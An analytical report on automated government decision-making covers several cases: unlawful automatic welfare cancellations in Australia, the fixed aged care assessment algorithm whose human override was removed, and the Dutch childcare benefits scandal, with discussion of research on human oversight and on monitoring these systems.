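After the amendment, officials continued to investigate excuses. If they did not accept an excuse, they recorded the failure, and the software immediately cancelled the payment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the system did not let officials use their new discretion, and that they did not try to. This led to 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024.

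An official took part in each of these cases but decided only whether there was an excuse, and the penalty followed automatically. The department could still truthfully have described the process as having a human in the loop.

Automation was not unlawful in itself. The Social Security (Administration) Act allows the department's Secretary to use computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the Secretary's own. But a program that cancels every payment it reaches is not exercising discretion. Australian courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion, so the Ombudsman's guidance advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating a discretion.

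Automating this step also had little benefit. The 985 cancellations averaged fewer than two per working day nationwide. A few officials could have properly considered each person's circumstances in part of their working time.

### Why the software stayed the same

The department told the Ombudsman that the amendment was meant to "better reflect existing practice", so it planned no changes to procedures or software. Its policy team assumed that the lawyers knew about the automatic cancellations, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording meant. The lawyers later said that they had never designed the amendment to support automated decisions.

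Services Australia nearly caught the problem. In April 2021, a year before the law changed, it asked for details about the removal of "must" and said a meeting on its questions was "critically important". The agencies met four days later. The department then wrote that the bill was not intended to change any processes and that, as it understood the discussion, Services Australia would not be affected. Services Australia raised no further concerns, and the bill went to Parliament a month later.

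The department's belief had some basis, since the explanatory memorandum also said that no changes in practice were expected. But an official's legal powers depend on what Parliament enacted, and the new section contained a broad discretion. Bovens and Zouridis worried that system designers would make law by deciding what its vague terms meant. Here no one asked the designers to change anything, so they had no new interpretation to make.

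Routine checks missed the error too. The department tested whether its software followed its business rules, but the Ombudsman saw no assurance that the tests also checked it against the law. Services Australia had a quality check for decisions that legislation did not support, but its checkers also assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful, so they were unlikely to flag it.

The department did find ordinary bugs, though it found some of them slowly. In DEWR's *Secretary's opening statement to Senate Education and Employment References Committee* (2025), Natalie James, then Secretary, described three faults that had affected 1,326 people. Since 2018, one had kept people in the penalty zone for too long. IT staff noticed it in 2020 but misjudged its effect, and the fix they released in 2023 created another fault. These bugs made the software do things its designers had not intended, but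 the unlawful cancellations happened when it worked as designed, so testing it against the design could not reveal the problem.

Two things had gone wrong, and they need different remedies. First, the specification never included the legal constraint. In Van de Poel's terms, Parliament had changed a norm and nobody translated it into a design requirement. A short requirement could have barred the system from cancelling a payment until an authorised official had recorded a decision, with reasons, that cancellation was appropriate. Engineers can build and test that, but they cannot ensure that the official thinks carefully before completing the form.

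No one was responsible for checking the software when the law changed. Adding the missing requirement would have fixed the 2022 problem, but to prevent similar problems after later amendments, an agency needs a record of which parts of the software carry out which sections of the law, and someone to review those parts whenever Parliament amends a section. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended that both agencies write down who is responsible for this before anyone starts drafting a bill, and that they keep checking their systems against the law afterwards.

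### Ten months to stop

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, while advising the department on something else. The department took nearly six weeks to ask formally for advice on it and received a draft in March 2024. It stopped the cancellations on 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the first warning, and made no public announcement. It did not brief the Ombudsman until late November.

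James told the Senate in 2025 that the problem "became clear" in July 2024 and that the department had then stopped the cancellations at once. The Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have stopped in September 2023, but thought the draft advice gave it enough reason to act. He wrote that the department appeared to pass the risk to job seekers by continuing. If the cancellations came at a steady rate, more than 100 of the 985 happened after the draft advice arrived. The department should have paused well before it was certain, because an unnecessary pause would only have let a few people keep their benefit for longer, while an unlawful cancellation left someone without income for at least four weeks.

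James also had to consider whether she was allowed to stop the cancellations. InnovationAus' *Govt’s employment tech raises legal doubts* reported that when senators questioned her about the wider framework, she replied, "I can’t not administer the [Social Security] Act". To stop the cancellations, she relied on her general responsibility for administering the law. The word "may" arguably helped, since the law no longer required her officials to cancel anyone's payment.

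The July pause did not stop all automatic cancellations, because it covered only those for persistent failures. The department went on cancelling payments when people whose payments it had suspended did not get back in touch with employment services within four weeks. It paused those cancellations on 24 September 2024, at about the time it discovered that the software was counting the four weeks from the wrong date, which gave people two days too few. A further 45 people wrongly lost their payments automatically under this rule. Deloitte counts 45 cancellations between October and December, so they seem to have happened after the September pause.

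The most likely reason is that the pause depended on staff rather than code. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), notes that the department was still pausing cancellations manually. A manager with the authority to stop a system also needs a switch that works, and someone should test it before it is needed.

### The safeguard that never arrived

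The 2022 act that changed "must" to "may" also required the Secretary to issue a digital protections framework, a legally binding set of rules on natural justice, human rights, transparency, freedom from bias, privacy and accessibility in digital employment services. Parliament set no deadline. The department drafted the rules during 2022 and 2023, then postponed them after the Robodebt inquiry into harmful automation so that they would match whatever the government decided for all agencies. The Ombudsman pointed out that the Secretary could have issued the rules and replaced them later.

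DEWR says it consulted the public on a draft of the framework in September 2026 and was still considering the responses in late October. Introducing the framework earlier probably would not have prevented the unlawful cancellations. The department told the Ombudsman that the draft mostly put existing protections into law, and the error had gone undetected under those protections. The framework would have helped only if it had included a specific duty to check the software against the law.

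### Answering the question afterwards

In June 2025 the department began writing to the 964 people. It decided to compensate only those who would have kept their payment if someone had exercised the discretion properly. In effect, its reviewers went back to the old files and made the discretionary decisions that had been left out when the software was used.

By 1 December 2025 they had recommended compensation for 651 people, or 68%. This implies that the department itself judged cancellation to have been the wrong response in those cases. The reviewers were working from old records and knew that the department was at fault, so officials at the time might have been stricter. Even so, the missing step was clearly more than a formality. The 604 people paid by then received about A$1,445 each, roughly four weeks' benefit.

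The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought this approach unfair. The cancellations were unlawful even where a proper decision would have had the same result, and the people affected lost their payments just as immediately. Anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees had to make a separate claim, with evidence from up to three years earlier, to correct a mistake the agencies had made. The first letters did not give the date of the cancellation. In February 2025, seven months into the pause, Services Australia was still warning people that their next failure could lead to cancellation.

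First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but 16% of people using the employment services. The software cancelled the payment of everyone who reached the last step without an accepted excuse, so this disparity must have arisen earlier, when firms recorded failures and officials judged excuses. The Ombudsman found that the firms passed too little information to Services Australia and that a high proportion of their decisions were later overturned. Having a person decide carefully at the last step would give someone another chance to notice earlier mistakes, but it would not by itself fix them.

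### Repairs and a contested restart

Deloitte finished its review in June 2025. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's summary, Deloitte found that the system had become increasingly unstable and that its logic did not match the law's intent, and could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions. DEWR and Services Australia accepted the recommendations in the first report that applied to them. DEWR admitted that its checks were "fragmented across legal, policy and operations", and also accepted the recommendations in the second report that applied to it.

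In late 2025 the government announced A$44 million for repairs, largely to pay for human decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). Simon Duggan, James's successor, reported in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (2026) that by August 2026 the two agencies had agreed on a protocol for who does what when legislation changes. He also promised that cancellations for persistent failures would stay paused until officials were making the decisions the law requires, and he expects them to resume in early 2027.

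On 26 October 2026 the department resumed cancelling the payments of people who do not get back in touch within four weeks, and suspending the payments of people who refuse suitable work. Welfare and legal groups had objected a week earlier in a statement published by the Antipoverty Centre (2026), *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, which says the department had cancelled more than 80,000 payments in a single year under the cancellation rules that have now returned. Economic Justice Australia, which represents community legal centres, estimates that about 310,000 people have had payments cancelled illegally. If that estimate is roughly right, the 964 confirmed cases are a very small share of the total.

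The Australian Council of Social Service objected that the cancellations were returning before the digital protections were in place. This is a strong point because the department could have waited a few months for its own safeguards. The groups also want the government to abolish the penalties altogether. Duggan answers that the department has to operate the law that Parliament enacted. He is right about the limits of his role. An agency that must always act lawfully cannot permanently ignore a law because it is harsh, so the case for abolition has to go to ministers and Parliament.

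### Rules for every agency

Australia still has no general law on automated decisions by its federal agencies. After the Robodebt inquiry, the government agreed only to consider creating or expanding a body to oversee such decisions (iTnews, *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*). In its 2024 consultation paper, *Use of automated decision making by government*, the Attorney-General's Department counted 46 instances of legislation that authorises automated decisions, some with detailed safeguards and some with none. The consultation ended in January 2025. Eighteen months later, the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework (Pollock 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*).

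Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, introduced a private member's bill on 7 September 2026. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) lists its main elements as openness about where agencies use automation, human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, and a right to fast review. She cited a recent dispute over an aged care tool whose results staff could not overrule. The bill would also generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, according to a summary on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). It was still before Parliament in late November, and private members' bills seldom pass without government support.

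Parliament's drafting office, OPC, has meanwhile tightened its advice to departments. According to its *Instructor Guidance Note Automated decision making* (2026), Senate committees will examine any provision that authorises automated decisions, to see whether it covers discretionary judgements or could let the system apply fixed criteria inflexibly to cases that should be decided on their merits. This is useful for new systems, but it would probably have missed the 2022 amendment, which added a discretion to an already automated process and did not itself authorise automation. Anyone checking that bill also needed to know what the existing software did.

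A narrower duty takes effect on 10 December 2026, when the Privacy Act will require organisations to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* notes that this can apply even where a person makes the final decision. Such a notice could have told job seekers that software was involved in cancelling their payments, but it would not have told them that the software left out a decision the law required.

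## Whether an assessor may overrule the result: aged care in Australia

Since November 2025, an Australian aged care assessor who visits an older woman at home and thinks the software has given her too little help has had no power to change the result. The law itself removed that discretion, whereas in the welfare scandal that followed Robodebt, officials had discretion that their software did not allow for. The Commonwealth Ombudsman agrees that this is what the aged care law says, so the argument is about what the law ought to be.

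### From an interview to a support level

Support at Home is the national programme that pays for care and household help so that older people can stay in their own homes. It began on 1 November 2025, when a new Aged Care Act took effect. An assessor from an organisation under contract to the government first interviews each applicant and fills in a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. The questionnaire includes 11 standard clinical tests, covering areas such as memory, mobility, continence and depression, and the assessor uses whichever ones apply. An algorithm turns the answers into a classification, which sets the person's level of funding, and a separate algorithm sets a priority category.

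The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the classification algorithm as rules-based, so the same answers always produce the same level. The algorithm has three layers, according to documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law. The first covers what the person can do, and the second covers how well they are already getting the help they need. The third adds "compounding factors", which make the person's situation more complicated than that of others with similar abilities and help. Anyone can read the first two layers in the Aged Care Rules 2025, but the Rules omit the third, which consists of regression equations.

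In an invented example, Joan and Vera are both 84, and neither can shower safely alone. Joan's son helps her every morning, so the second layer counts much of her need as met, and Vera gets a higher level. That rule is sensible, but Joan mentions that her son is starting a job in another city next month. If the questionnaire has nowhere to record this, Joan gets a level that will be too low within weeks. An official called an assessment delegate makes the formal decision on her classification. The delegate may read a note about the son, but has to apply the criteria in the Rules.

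### How the override disappeared

The department began a three-month live trial of the tool in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. It then asked Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, whether the data were good enough to build a classification system on. The firm's review, which is among the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing documents, found little data for some of the tests. Fewer than 3% of participants had completed the depression scale or either of the two incontinence scales, probably because few people met the criteria for them. Assessors had also rarely used the cognition tests, including one for Indigenous Australians, until the department reminded them halfway through the trial.

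Taylor Fry mainly judged whether the data was good enough for a system running alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25. The firm thought it prudent to run any such system for a while before letting it determine funding. It did not review the model, and it treated the question of whether the system could replace a human decision-maker as "out of scope". It understood that the department would test the model substantially first, and that the results would help determine how far a person would keep the final say.

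The government seems to have decided to remove the override before most of the testing could happen. Officials told a Senate hearing that the decision came in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Assessors apparently heard much later. HelloCare (2026), an aged care news site, says they had expected to exercise clinical judgement over the algorithm's results until the programme launched without that option.

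The new edition of the assessment manual came out on 31 October 2025, the day before the launch. It let assessors override the algorithm only to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, such as restorative or end-of-life care. They could no longer move someone from level 3 of ongoing home support to level 4, for example. In its talking points for calls to assessment organisations, the department presented this as a clarification, but also described the permitted circumstances as "now limited". In one prepared answer, it said assessors could not override the result for First Nations people but should consider using culturally appropriate tests.

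The software kept the override function and still prompted assessors for a reason. Officials planned to monitor from the first day how often assessors used the function, and to raise any use outside the guidance with the organisations as part of managing their contracts.

### Was the algorithm ever trialled?

Critics often say that nobody tested the algorithm before the launch. Aged Care Guide, an information site for families, reports that this came out at Senate estimates, the hearings where senators question officials about spending. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the department points to the 22,000 assessments of 2023, and to more than 200,000 from 2024–25 that informed changes to the algorithm. The two accounts are consistent if they refer to tests of different things.

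| Evidence | What it could show | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Live trial, 2023 | Whether the questions worked, and what data they produced | How well the later algorithm would classify people |
| Taylor Fry's review | Whether the trial data were complete and reliable | Whether the model was good enough to replace a person |
| Over 200,000 assessments, 2024–25 | Where the algorithm needed changes | How the final version would work under the new Act |

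The department tested the questionnaire at length and used the results to build and adjust the algorithm. These trials did not test the arrangement that began in November 2025, in which the final algorithm set the level and nobody could change it. The Ombudsman made a similar point, saying that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

The missing trial would have been fairly easy to design. Assessors could have recorded the level they thought right before seeing the algorithm's answer. A panel of clinicians could then have examined a sample of the disagreements without knowing which answers were the algorithm's. From this, the department could have estimated how often the algorithm and the assessors were each wrong, and in which direction. The present rules make these errors harder to estimate, because an assessor who must accept the result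 has little reason to record a disagreement.

### The case for a fixed result

The department's main argument is consistency. Before the software, the help a person received could depend on which assessor visited. Under the new system, people with similar abilities and needs should get the same funding wherever they live. Coglianese and Lai's warning about overlooking the failings of human decision-makers applies here, because some assessors are more generous than others and some families are much better at arguing their case.

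The second argument is that an assessor who raises one person's level spends money that someone else is waiting for. Suppose, with invented figures, that a budget of $30 million supports 1,000 people at an average of $30,000 each. If assessors move one person in five up a level, at an extra $10,000 each, the average rises to $32,000 and the budget covers about 938 people. The other 62 go without. The assessors never meet them, so they are badly placed to weigh those people's needs against the needs of the person being assessed.

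These are good reasons to limit overrides, and perhaps to cap what they can cost, but weaker reasons to have none. A fixed algorithm gives the same result to everyone with the same answers, so it treats people alike only if the questionnaire picks up everything that matters. Joan would get the same level as a woman whose son is staying put.

The results are also less consistent than they look, because people still supply the answers. Two assessors may score the same walk across a room differently. An assessor who thinks the result is wrong but isn't allowed to change it can go back and mark the person's mobility a little lower, which overrides the result and records a false reason for doing so. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens, but it would resemble the strategic behaviour of the inspectors in Zouridis and colleagues' review.

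*DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, in The Medical Republic, reports that the department responded to complaints about wrong results by pointing to the assessors who fill in the form. Monique Ryan, an independent member of Parliament, replied that the department had "missed the point". Her objection has some merit, since an assessor can do everything right and still get a result they think is wrong. But some wrong results probably do come from wrong answers on the form, and an override would be a poor remedy for those. The delegate can already ask for a correction within 42 days.

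### What the critics say is wrong with it

Lynda Henderson, a consultant in aged care, belonged to a working group that contributed to the tool's design. She told HelloCare that the government's system fundamentally betrayed what the group had meant to build. Peter Willcocks, who sits on the government's aged care advisory panel, has compared it to Robodebt. The two are alike in that staff can see a mistake and can't fix it, but they differ legally, because Robodebt's averaging was unlawful and this algorithm follows criteria set out in legal rules.

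Aged Care Insite, a trade publication, published a more technical objection. Each of the 11 instruments has an error rate, and the errors compound when the tool combines the results. If each instrument were wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, a full set of 11 would contain at least one error about 43% of the time (1 − 0.95^11). That overstates the problem, because few people take all 11 tests and many errors would not change the level. A more serious problem, according to the article, is that no study shows how well the assessments predict the services people go on to need, so nobody can say how good the algorithm is. The article also raises the possibility that the algorithm systematically gives people less than experts would.

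Complaints about the new system go beyond the tool. *Implementation of Aged Care Reforms* (2026), a letter from crossbench members of Parliament to the aged care minister, Sam Rae, asks how the government will deal with "significant problems" in the reforms as a whole. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool among the settings that are "all too often accelerating decline". It also lists long waits and rising prices, so a better algorithm would solve only part of the problem.

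### What the reviews can tell us

People who disagree with the level they are assigned have 28 days to ask the department in writing to reconsider. Officials counted 989 requests in the first five months, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25, according to *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by David Batt, a politician from the opposition Coalition. That is about 198 a month, up from 14. Some increase was likely anyway, because a new programme and a new Act began on the same day.

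If assessments continued at roughly the pace of 2024–25, a little over 1% of them led to a request. This share is a poor measure of how many results were wrong, because many people who need help to wash or cook will not write to a department within four weeks. Someone with dementia may need a relative to notice the problem first.

Aged Care Guide gives outcomes for 541 review requests. Reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Another 215 requests were withdrawn, and 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed 59% of the decisions they ruled on, but only 24% of all those submitted for review. Neither figure is the algorithm's error rate, because people with a good case are more likely to ask for a review, and a reviewer may have changed a level because an answer on the form was wrong. Still, the 59% figure gives the department reason to look for the same faults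 in cases where nobody complained.

### The Senate, the minister and the Ombudsman

Senator Anne Ruston, the shadow minister for health and aged care, introduced a bill to restore the override. By early July 2026 the Senate had passed it, with the governing Labor Party voting against. Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that Rae then promised his own mechanism for contested results, while the opposition insisted that only legislation could guarantee a human review.

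The Commonwealth Ombudsman had already opened an investigation, which the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported. He had warned about a similar problem in a different system in *What if the computer is wrong?* (September 2025), where he responded to one man's complaint by urging agencies to be willing to check automated decisions.

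His report on aged care came out on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes, he found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. He recommended legislation to let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation, which does not commit it to act, and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases.

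He also found that the department had not complied with the Robodebt inquiry's recommendations on transparency and on auditing automated decisions. The department could hardly create an audit body alone, but the criticism about transparency is harder to answer. In October 2025 an official wrote in an internal email that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could scrutinise it. But the equations were still not in the Rules, and a year later the Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box". Both descriptions can be right, since even a simple formula is opaque to people who can't see it. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman was not yet sure that outsiders could use it to reproduce a result.

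The investigation did not determine whether the algorithm's results were clinically sound or estimate how often they were wrong. It provides strong evidence about the powers of staff and the quality of public information, but almost none about whether assessors would do better than the algorithm. The government has announced an independent review of both algorithms, due to report in the first half of 2027, which could provide some of the missing evidence.

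A second parliamentary inquiry, the Senate Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program* (2025), covers access, fees, hardship assistance and the programme's effect on First Nations communities, and is due to report on 24 November 2026. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. If only the older person can start a review, the route will miss many of the people who now never ask for reconsideration.

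### Do people overrule machines well?

Ben Green, an American researcher, is sceptical of human oversight, the remedy that almost everyone in this dispute wants. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people often cannot do what these policies require, such as spotting the algorithm's mistakes. A policy can then do harm by making a faulty system look safe and by shifting the blame for its failures onto front-line staff. Green would require agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works, and would have the public review that evidence before the agency adopts the algorithm.

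The experiments partly support him. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias, which is deferring to a machine too readily, and selective adherence, which is following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype. Their Dutch participants made hypothetical decisions about teachers' contracts, with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert.

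| Study | Participants | More deference to the algorithm than to an expert? | More adherence when advice fitted a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | No | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 | No | Yes, whatever the source of the advice |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

The third study took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. The results are reassuring only in that people did not trust the algorithm more than an expert, and they may have trusted both too much.

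Advice can also change people's priorities. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Green and Yiling Chen gave 2,140 members of the public simulated government decisions. In the government loan decisions, seeing a risk score made participants more cautious about risk, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. These were lay people in an online exercise, so the effect may differ in size for trained assessors. But an assessor who sees "level 3" before forming her own view may well start to think of level 4 as generous.

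The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), in which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the system at the task, and to do worse than the system alone when the system was better.

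A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose the algorithm gives the right level to 90 people in 100. Assessors correct six of the ten wrong results, which sounds impressive, but they also change nine of the 90 right ones. Now only 87 people have the right level. Let a be the share of results that are right, f the share of wrong results that assessors fix, and s the share of right results that they spoil. An override improves accuracy only when

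f × (1 − a) > s × a

With a at 0.9 and f at 0.6, s has to stay below about 6.7%. This limit falls as the algorithm becomes more accurate, so assessors need to show more restraint in overruling it. The formula counts every error equally, but the government doesn't have to. If setting a level too low puts someone in hospital and setting it too high wastes some money, assessors could spoil more results than they fix and still do good on balance.

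Nobody has published a, f or s for the Australian tool. Participants in experiments usually see much the same information as the algorithm, but an assessor has met Joan and can learn about her son. This is one reason to expect assessors to do better than most participants. The Allegheny screeners, who had the caller's account and the underlying records, caught many of the scores that were wrongly low.

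### Splitting the task

In *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance* (2019), Matthew Young, Justin Bullock and Jesse Lecy offer a way to decide which parts of such a job to automate. They treat discretion as carrying out tasks that require nontrivial decisions, and call it artificial discretion when a machine does this. They compare it with human discretion according to how precisely someone can specify the task and how complex its setting is. Machines have the clearest advantage where the task is specific and the setting simple. They can handle more cases at lower cost, and sometimes do the work better. But Young and colleagues also see serious problems for equity, manageability and political support, which savings don't offset.

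Aged care assessment includes both specific and less specific tasks. Working out a level from a completed form is specific, and software does it better than a tired person with a calculator would. Deciding whether the form gives an adequate picture of someone's life is much less specific, because nobody can list in advance everything that might matter. The 2025 rules automated the first task but made no provision for the second.

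### What an override needs

Assessors first need legal authority to overrule the result. A more lenient manual would not help, because the Rules prescribe the level. Assessors should be able to lower the level as well as raise it, or their changes will only ever increase costs. Requiring a second signature for changes of more than one level would address part of the department's concern about money. Assessors will also be unable to use the power in practice if their organisation fears for its contract whenever they do.

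An assessor also needs to see how the algorithm reached its result, because she cannot check "Level 3" on its own. If the screen showed that the second layer had counted Joan's need as met because of her son, she would spot the problem at once. On a sample of cases, she should record her own view before she sees the level. This would protect her view from the anchoring effect and give the department the measurements it lacks.

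About 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, for an average of 53.5 days, according to the Australian National Audit Office. A queue that long is a reason to accept the result, which is always the quickest option. But letting assessors override results and explain why would take little extra time. If they overrode 5% of 200,000 assessments a year and spent half an hour explaining each one, that would take 5,000 hours, or about three full-time staff for the whole country.

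The explanations have to be specific enough for someone else to test. A colleague can check "Son provides daily showering and leaves on 3 March", but "Client needs more help" could justify anything. The software already asks for a reason, so the department would need to change very little to collect these explanations.

Someone then has to read the reasons together. If one organisation overrides 20% of its results and its neighbours override 3%, its staff may be too generous, or the people they visit may have needs that the questionnaire misses. Checking a sample of files would usually show which. The department already planned to watch for overrides that broke its guidance, but it could also use the same records to find where the algorithm fails. If fifty assessors write that a carer is about to leave, the department should add a question about it, and the next person in Joan's situation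 will get the right level without an override.

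## Monitoring a system in use: the Dutch benefits service

The reasons aged care assessors give for overriding a result could help an agency find out where its system fails. So could records of which groups are most often checked by mistake and how often people win their appeals. During the 2010s the Dutch benefits service, Dienst Toeslagen, could have gathered most of this evidence from its own files while it was driving thousands of families into debt over childcare benefit. Since 2022 it has used a much less punitive algorithm to find parents who need help, and auditors have found serious gaps in how it controls that algorithm too.

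### The childcare benefits scandal

Childcare benefit covers part of the cost of nurseries and childminders. The amount depends on a family's income, the number of children and the hours of care. If these change during the year and nobody corrects the record, the parents may have to repay a large sum.

In 2013 the service began using a risk classification model to score each new application, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The model had learned from past applications known to be correct or incorrect. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The service had a valid reason to use information like this, since foreign parents qualify only if they live in the country legally. But the model raised the risk scores of non-citizens, even those who met every condition.

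Officials who reviewed these files got no explanation of the score, according to a 2021 investigation by the human rights organisation Amnesty International. The software had learned from examples how to combine its inputs, and it produced only a score. A reviewer therefore couldn't tell whether a file stood out because the childcare hours were implausible or because the mother was Moroccan. The reviewer knew only that the score was high, which may well have made her look harder for faults.

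Much of the harm came from what the service did next. It often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution, which left some parents owing tens of thousands of euros. When it suspected a childminding agency, it sometimes stopped payments to all the agency's clients. The service could have done both without a model. A fairer score would have spread these demands more evenly across nationalities, but they would have been just as unreasonable.

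The Dutch data protection authority found the service's handling of childcare benefit unlawful, discriminatory and in breach of privacy law, as Security Management's *Algoritmes en discriminatie hebben hoofdrol in privacytoezicht* recounts. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned a month later. A second inquiry, whose report the Tweede Kamer (the lower house of parliament) published in 2024, concluded that the service had acted unlawfully and that fraud control had violated people's rights to privacy and equal treatment. It also criticised the administrative courts for siding too readily with the agency. For managers monitoring such a system, a low rate of successful appeals can therefore mean either that the agency is usually right or that judges are too deferential.

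By 2025 the budget for compensating parents had reached about €11.65 billion, according to the court of audit's answers to members of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2025).

### What managers could have seen

From the model's first months, the service could have used just a spreadsheet to compare how often reviewers found errors in the files of Dutch and foreign applicants selected for review. If reviewers found errors less often in the foreign applicants' files, the service was probably checking foreigners on weaker evidence. The comparison might still have missed the problem, because a reviewer who counts every missing document as an error can find one in almost any file.

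Managers could also have compared the amount demanded from each parent with the amount of the error behind it. A list of parents who had to repay more than €10,000 over an error of less than €500 would have required no statistical analysis and should have alarmed anyone who read it.

By 2017 managers did not need figures to see that the service was treating families too harshly. That year the National Ombudsman published an investigation of 232 families whose benefit the service had stopped, and called their treatment disproportionately harsh. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the service, had already written an internal memo in March saying that it had acted wrongly towards these parents and should compensate them. Neither she nor the Ombudsman had the authority to change the service's decisions, and managers did not follow her advice. Parliament learned of the memo only in 2020.

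Palmen is now the junior minister in charge of compensation. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported that members of parliament complained in October 2026 that she had offered no concrete steps to speed it up. The government had hoped to finish by the end of 2027 but will probably miss that target. She put the cost of each extra year at about €200 million.

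The compensation scheme seems to have made the opposite mistake. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, the finance ministry wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid each of them €30,000 or more, at least €600 million in total. Senior officials and responsible politicians ignored several internal warnings, and genuine victims waited longer as a result. Reluctance to scrutinise parents' claims was understandable after a scandal about distrust, but the ministry could have checked a few hundred accepted claims at random, without taking money back from anyone, to find out early how loose its test was.

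### An algorithm for offering help

After the first inquiry, the government promised to help parents avoid large repayments. The benefits service now offers some of them a personal guide, who explains the rules, corrects wrong details with the parent's agreement and can help arrange a payment plan. *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2024 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2025), by the Dutch court of audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), examines Persoonlijk begeleiden ("personal guidance"), the algorithm that finds these parents.

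The service introduced a predictive model for this in 2020, soon shut it down because it lacked privacy safeguards, and restarted it in 2021. An evaluation then found that the model took too little account of what parents could afford, so guides were offering help to people who said they could easily pay. In 2022 the service replaced the model with a simple search that ranks parents by their number of outstanding childcare repayments and considers their ability to pay. This was good managerial monitoring because someone checked whether the people on the list needed help and changed the design after finding that many didn't.

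Since 2022 the service has approached 7,885 parents, and by June 2024 guides had finished working with 1,841 of them. Guides estimate that 80% to 90% of their contacts come from the algorithm. The corrections lowered the repayment in 536 cases and raised it in 296, so an offer of help can leave a parent owing more. The Algemene Rekenkamer still thinks the algorithm adds great value, because it reaches parents the service would otherwise not find.

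The auditors also checked how the service controlled 55 possible risks, and found many weaknesses. The service had no up-to-date data protection impact assessment, the study of privacy risks that European law requires for systems like this. It had not tested for indirect discrimination, so some groups may be less likely to be offered help. Staff moved parents' data between systems by hand. The service had no formal procedure for changing the algorithm, and someone without permission might have altered it unnoticed.

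The auditors' most worrying finding concerned the guides' notes. Guides belong to supervision teams and also regularly do enforcement work. They store notes of their conversations in a shared case system, where colleagues who handle fraud can read them and use any evidence they contain. The system also records when a parent refuses a correction. The auditors could not rule out that accepting help might lead to a fraud investigation.

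Offering help to parents who don't need it is as harmless here as in Allegheny County only if guides don't pass on what parents tell them. A mother who admits she forgot to report shorter nursery hours is doing what the service wants, but her admission could be used as evidence against her. The service can't knowingly pay the wrong amount, so the guide has to correct the error. But the service could use the guide's notes to calculate the benefit while barring their use for choosing whom to investigate. Once someone has decided to adopt that rule, engineers can enforce most of it through access rights.

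In an exchange published by the Tweede Kamer, members of parliament asked whether these dangers had become real. The auditors answered that they had not investigated this, so there is no known case of the notes harming a parent. To find one, the service would need reliable records of who opened which notes and why.

The Algemene Rekenkamer expected the minister to bring the risks under better control during 2025. On 5 December 2026, Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reported that the service was still using the algorithm despite its serious flaws and had not entered it in the public register. In 2025 the service had told the auditors that it was giving other algorithms priority, partly because this one helps people and partly because it wanted to build a new predictive one. The auditors replied that controlling the risks is just as important when an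 algorithm is used to provide a service as when it is used for enforcement.

### Checking the claims the model passed over

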